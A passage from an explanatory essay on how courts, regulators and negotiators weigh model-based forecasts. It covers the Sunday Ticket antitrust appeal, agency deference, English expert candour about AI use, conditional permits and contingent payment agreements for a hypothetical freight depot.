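Sunday Ticket was a package of National Football League games that the satellite company DirecTV sold to viewers who wanted to follow teams from outside their area. Subscribers sued, alleging that the league's agreements had inflated the price. To show by how much, they had two economists model what viewers would have paid without the agreements. One used college football as a guide, since fans could watch many of its games on ordinary channels.

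In 2024 a jury found for the subscribers and awarded about $4.7 billion. The trial judge, Philip Gutierrez, then ruled that he should have excluded both economists' testimony. The law firm Stinson quotes him as accepting that such a model need not "perfectly reflect what the real world would have been". But he thought the economists hadn't explained how their alternative markets would have come about, including why broadcasters would have shown every NFL game without an extra charge. Without that testimony the subscribers couldn't prove their claims, so he entered judgment for the NFL.

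The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that judgment on 30 October 2026. According to the court staff's summary of *In re National Football League’s “Sunday Ticket” Antitrust Litigation*, expert opinions are "neither unfounded nor unreliable merely because they are impeachable" (open to attack). A judge may examine whether the methods are reliable and the data sufficient, but Gutierrez went further. The court restored the jury's finding that the NFL had broken the law.

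It still upheld his order for a new trial on damages, because of how the jury had apparently calculated them. The list price was $294 and the average household had paid $102.74. The jurors seem to have taken the difference, $191.26, as the overcharge and multiplied it by the number of subscriptions. Their award to households, $4,610,331,671.74, is exactly 24,105,049 times $191.26. But that difference is a discount, so the calculation measured how much subscribers had saved.

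The court could rule the models admissible and still reject a figure that came from neither of them. The admissibility ruling is also consistent with Rule 707, which is meant to ensure that a party offering AI evidence can show it is reliable, usually through an expert, since the NFL could cross-examine both economists.

The same court had been stricter a year earlier. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* it upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a weedkiller for a man's cancer without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause. Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds* (2025) reports that the court also rejected the idea that expert evidence is presumed admissible. Together, the two cases require a sponsor to prove that its method and data are sound, and leave its debatable assumptions to the jury.

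### How strict a gatekeeper should be

The argument for strict screening starts from the fact that jurors cannot rerun a model. They may find a precise number hard to forget even after the other side has attacked it, and the Sunday Ticket jurors went badly wrong after weeks of expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation, which wanted the NFL to win outright, called the appeal ruling a setback in *Ninth Inning, Inc. v. NFL* (2026). Strict screening also gives sponsors a reason to keep records and validate their models before trial. AI strengthens this argument, because a sponsor can now commission an analysis for a couple of dollars, while the opponent may need days of an expert's time to answer it.

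Lenient screening is easier to defend when a model describes something nobody can observe, such as the market that would have existed without an agreement. No one can validate such a model, so a judge who insisted on validation would reward whoever had distorted the market for longest. Exclusion is also crude, since it gives no weight to a forecast that deserves partial weight, and the judge who decides is seldom an engineer. Strict standards favour wealthy parties, because a developer can pay for a validation study that residents with a simple spreadsheet model can't afford.

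It makes sense to be lenient about simulations that the opponent can test, as the courts were with the crash simulations, and stricter about evidence the opponent can't test, such as the enhanced video in *Puloka*. The NFL had the economists' calculations and could hire its own economists to check them. A resident can't test a program that nobody outside the company may run, and can't do much in cross-examination.

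### When an agency relies on the model

Regulators and planning authorities seldom exclude evidence. They weigh what the parties submit, and a court may later review the decision. In US environmental cases, the judge decides only whether the agency was arbitrary in relying on the forecast, not whether the forecast is right. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. Courts stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous laws in 2024, but that change didn't affect technical forecasts.

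In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made environmental reviews still harder to challenge. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The court held that judges should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even a deficient report doesn't necessarily invalidate an approval if there is no reason to think a better one would have changed the agency's decision.

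A challenger therefore can't win just by producing another model with a worse result, because an agency may choose between reasonable models. Challengers have won by showing that a model didn't fit its subject or left out something that determined the answer. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a court rejected the use of a general air-pollution model for a chemical that didn't behave like a gas, because the model treated it as one. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the government had calculated that an Arctic oil project would slightly reduce greenhouse-gas emissions, because other oil would be used if the project didn't go ahead. The calculation left out how the extra supply would affect oil consumption abroad, and the Ninth Circuit overturned the approval. A similar challenge might fail today, since *Seven County* gives agencies more freedom to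 decide which indirect effects to study.

Timing also matters. When a court reviews a US federal agency's decision, it generally considers only the material the agency had when it decided, and may refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the public comment period. Suppose the depot needed approval from such an agency. If the residents submitted the 16.8-second forecast during the comment period, the agency would have to give a reasonable explanation for preferring 12 seconds. If they first produced it in court, they would probably be too late.

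Deference to an agency can also protect the sponsor's own model. Since 2023, US law has let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental report under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the report independently and take responsibility for it, but a judge will then treat the forecast as the agency's. Opponents should therefore ask how the agency checked the model and, if it didn't, make that their main objection.

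### England's reliance on candour

English civil courts seldom use juries, so they have less reason to exclude doubtful evidence and usually just give it less weight. A party needs the court's permission to rely on an expert, whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The expert's report must set out the substance of the client's instructions. The other side can ask to see the instructions themselves if it has reasonable grounds to think this account is inaccurate or incomplete.

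The courts are extending this duty of openness to AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge told experts to be open about using it, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. Requiring openness costs far less than a hearing on reliability, but it depends on the expert's honesty, and an expert who had asked a chatbot for a particular conclusion would be the least likely to mention it. Ontario is choosing formal rules instead, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the draft covers AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

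### What negotiators can do

A negotiator can't exclude a forecast and usually can't appeal after signing. The simplest protection is to adjust the sponsor's figure for bias, but a fixed adjustment doesn't work for long. If developers know that residents always add 40% to a forecast of delay, they can publish a lower figure to compensate.

The discount should depend on how much the residents can check. Residents near the depot might add 40% to a figure supplied without a run log, in line with the firm's past record, but only 5% to the average of twenty runs whose seeds they chose. Both corrections give 12.6 seconds for the depot, so allowing the check doesn't put the developer at a disadvantage.

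*Conditional approval* lets the project start while the authority finds out whether the forecast was right. The authority could grant the depot a permit with an evening-peak cap of 33 lorries an hour, which keeps the forecast delay low enough to satisfy the written claim. It could then have someone time the queues for a year and raise the cap if the delays match the forecast. This would also produce a record of the model's accuracy at this junction, which the developer couldn't supply at the start.

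Stopping something that is already running is slow, even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. The trial found none in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until 2023. A depot with staff and customers would be just as hard to close. The condition should therefore limit something the developer can change overnight, such as evening departures. The limit should tighten automatically, because if the authority had to hold a hearing first, the developer would have every reason to prolong it.

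### A promise to pay if the forecast is wrong

In a *contingent agreement*, the parties' obligations depend on later events. The authority might ask the depot developer to promise to pay 2 million if the measured added delay exceeds 15 seconds. The expected cost to the developer is 100,000 if the chance of that is 5%, and 1 million if it is 50%.

A contingent agreement can settle a dispute that an immediate cash payment can't. Suppose the developer sincerely puts the chance of the disputed outcome at 5%, the residents put it at 50%, and the developer promises to pay them 2 million if it happens. The promise has an expected cost of 100,000 by the developer's estimate and an expected value of a million by the residents'. Both sides may prefer it to any sum the developer would pay today.

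The developer's response is also evidence, but how much it reveals depends on what the permit is worth to the developer.

| Value of the permit to the developer | If the chance of paying is 5% | If it is 50% | What signing reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Neither would sign |
| 500,000 | Signs | Refuses | The developer thinks the risk is low |
| 10 million | Signs | Signs | Nothing about the risk |

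If the authority thinks the 5% and 50% cases are equally likely, it should estimate the overall chance of exceeding the limit at 27.5%. If every low-risk developer would sign and one high-risk developer in four would sign anyway, a signature lowers the estimate to 14%. That is a large drop from a contract alone, but the written claim requires 10% or less.

In the last row of the table, the developer gains far more than it could lose, so it will sign even if it expects to break the limit. To deter a developer with a 50% chance of paying the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 20 million. If the chance is 5%, a 20 million penalty costs the developer 1 million on average, so a developer with an accurate low forecast should still accept. A small firm may refuse because one unlucky year would bankrupt it, so its refusal is weaker evidence against the forecast than a large company's.

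A signature also shows only what the developer believes. A developer that has wrongly convinced itself that the two busiest depots are atypical will sign in good faith.

Disputes over measurement are the most common practical problem. In company sales, the buyer often agrees to pay more later if the business meets a target. The Delaware judge Travis Laster observed in *Airborne Health v. Squid Soap* (2009) that such terms often turn a disagreement over price into a later lawsuit over the outcome. The depot agreement needs to state who times the queues, on which evenings, and how to remove the effect of general traffic growth. One way to remove it is to time queues at a similar junction elsewhere in the town and subtract any increase there.

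The measurements also have to cover enough evenings. If the average delay varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, an average over five evenings could easily be off by 9 seconds. With 250 evenings, the margin of error is about 1.2 seconds. Even then, the difference between 14.9 and 15.1 seconds would decide whether the developer pays 2 million. If the developer instead owes 400,000 for each second over the limit, up to the same maximum, the payment at 15.1 seconds is only 40,000. The payment should go to road improvements and not to the residents, who would otherwise gain from longer queues.

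The developer may also be unable to pay. Many developers set up a separate company for each project. If that company has an even chance of having no money when the payment falls due, the promise costs the people behind it half as much on average. The authority can ask for a guarantee from the parent company, money held by a third party, or a bond from a bank or insurer.

None of this works if the harm can't be undone. Spending two million on the junction later won't help a patient whose ambulance was stuck in the queue. If that is a serious risk, the authority should limit the lorries from the first day, or refuse the permit until the developer has better evidence.
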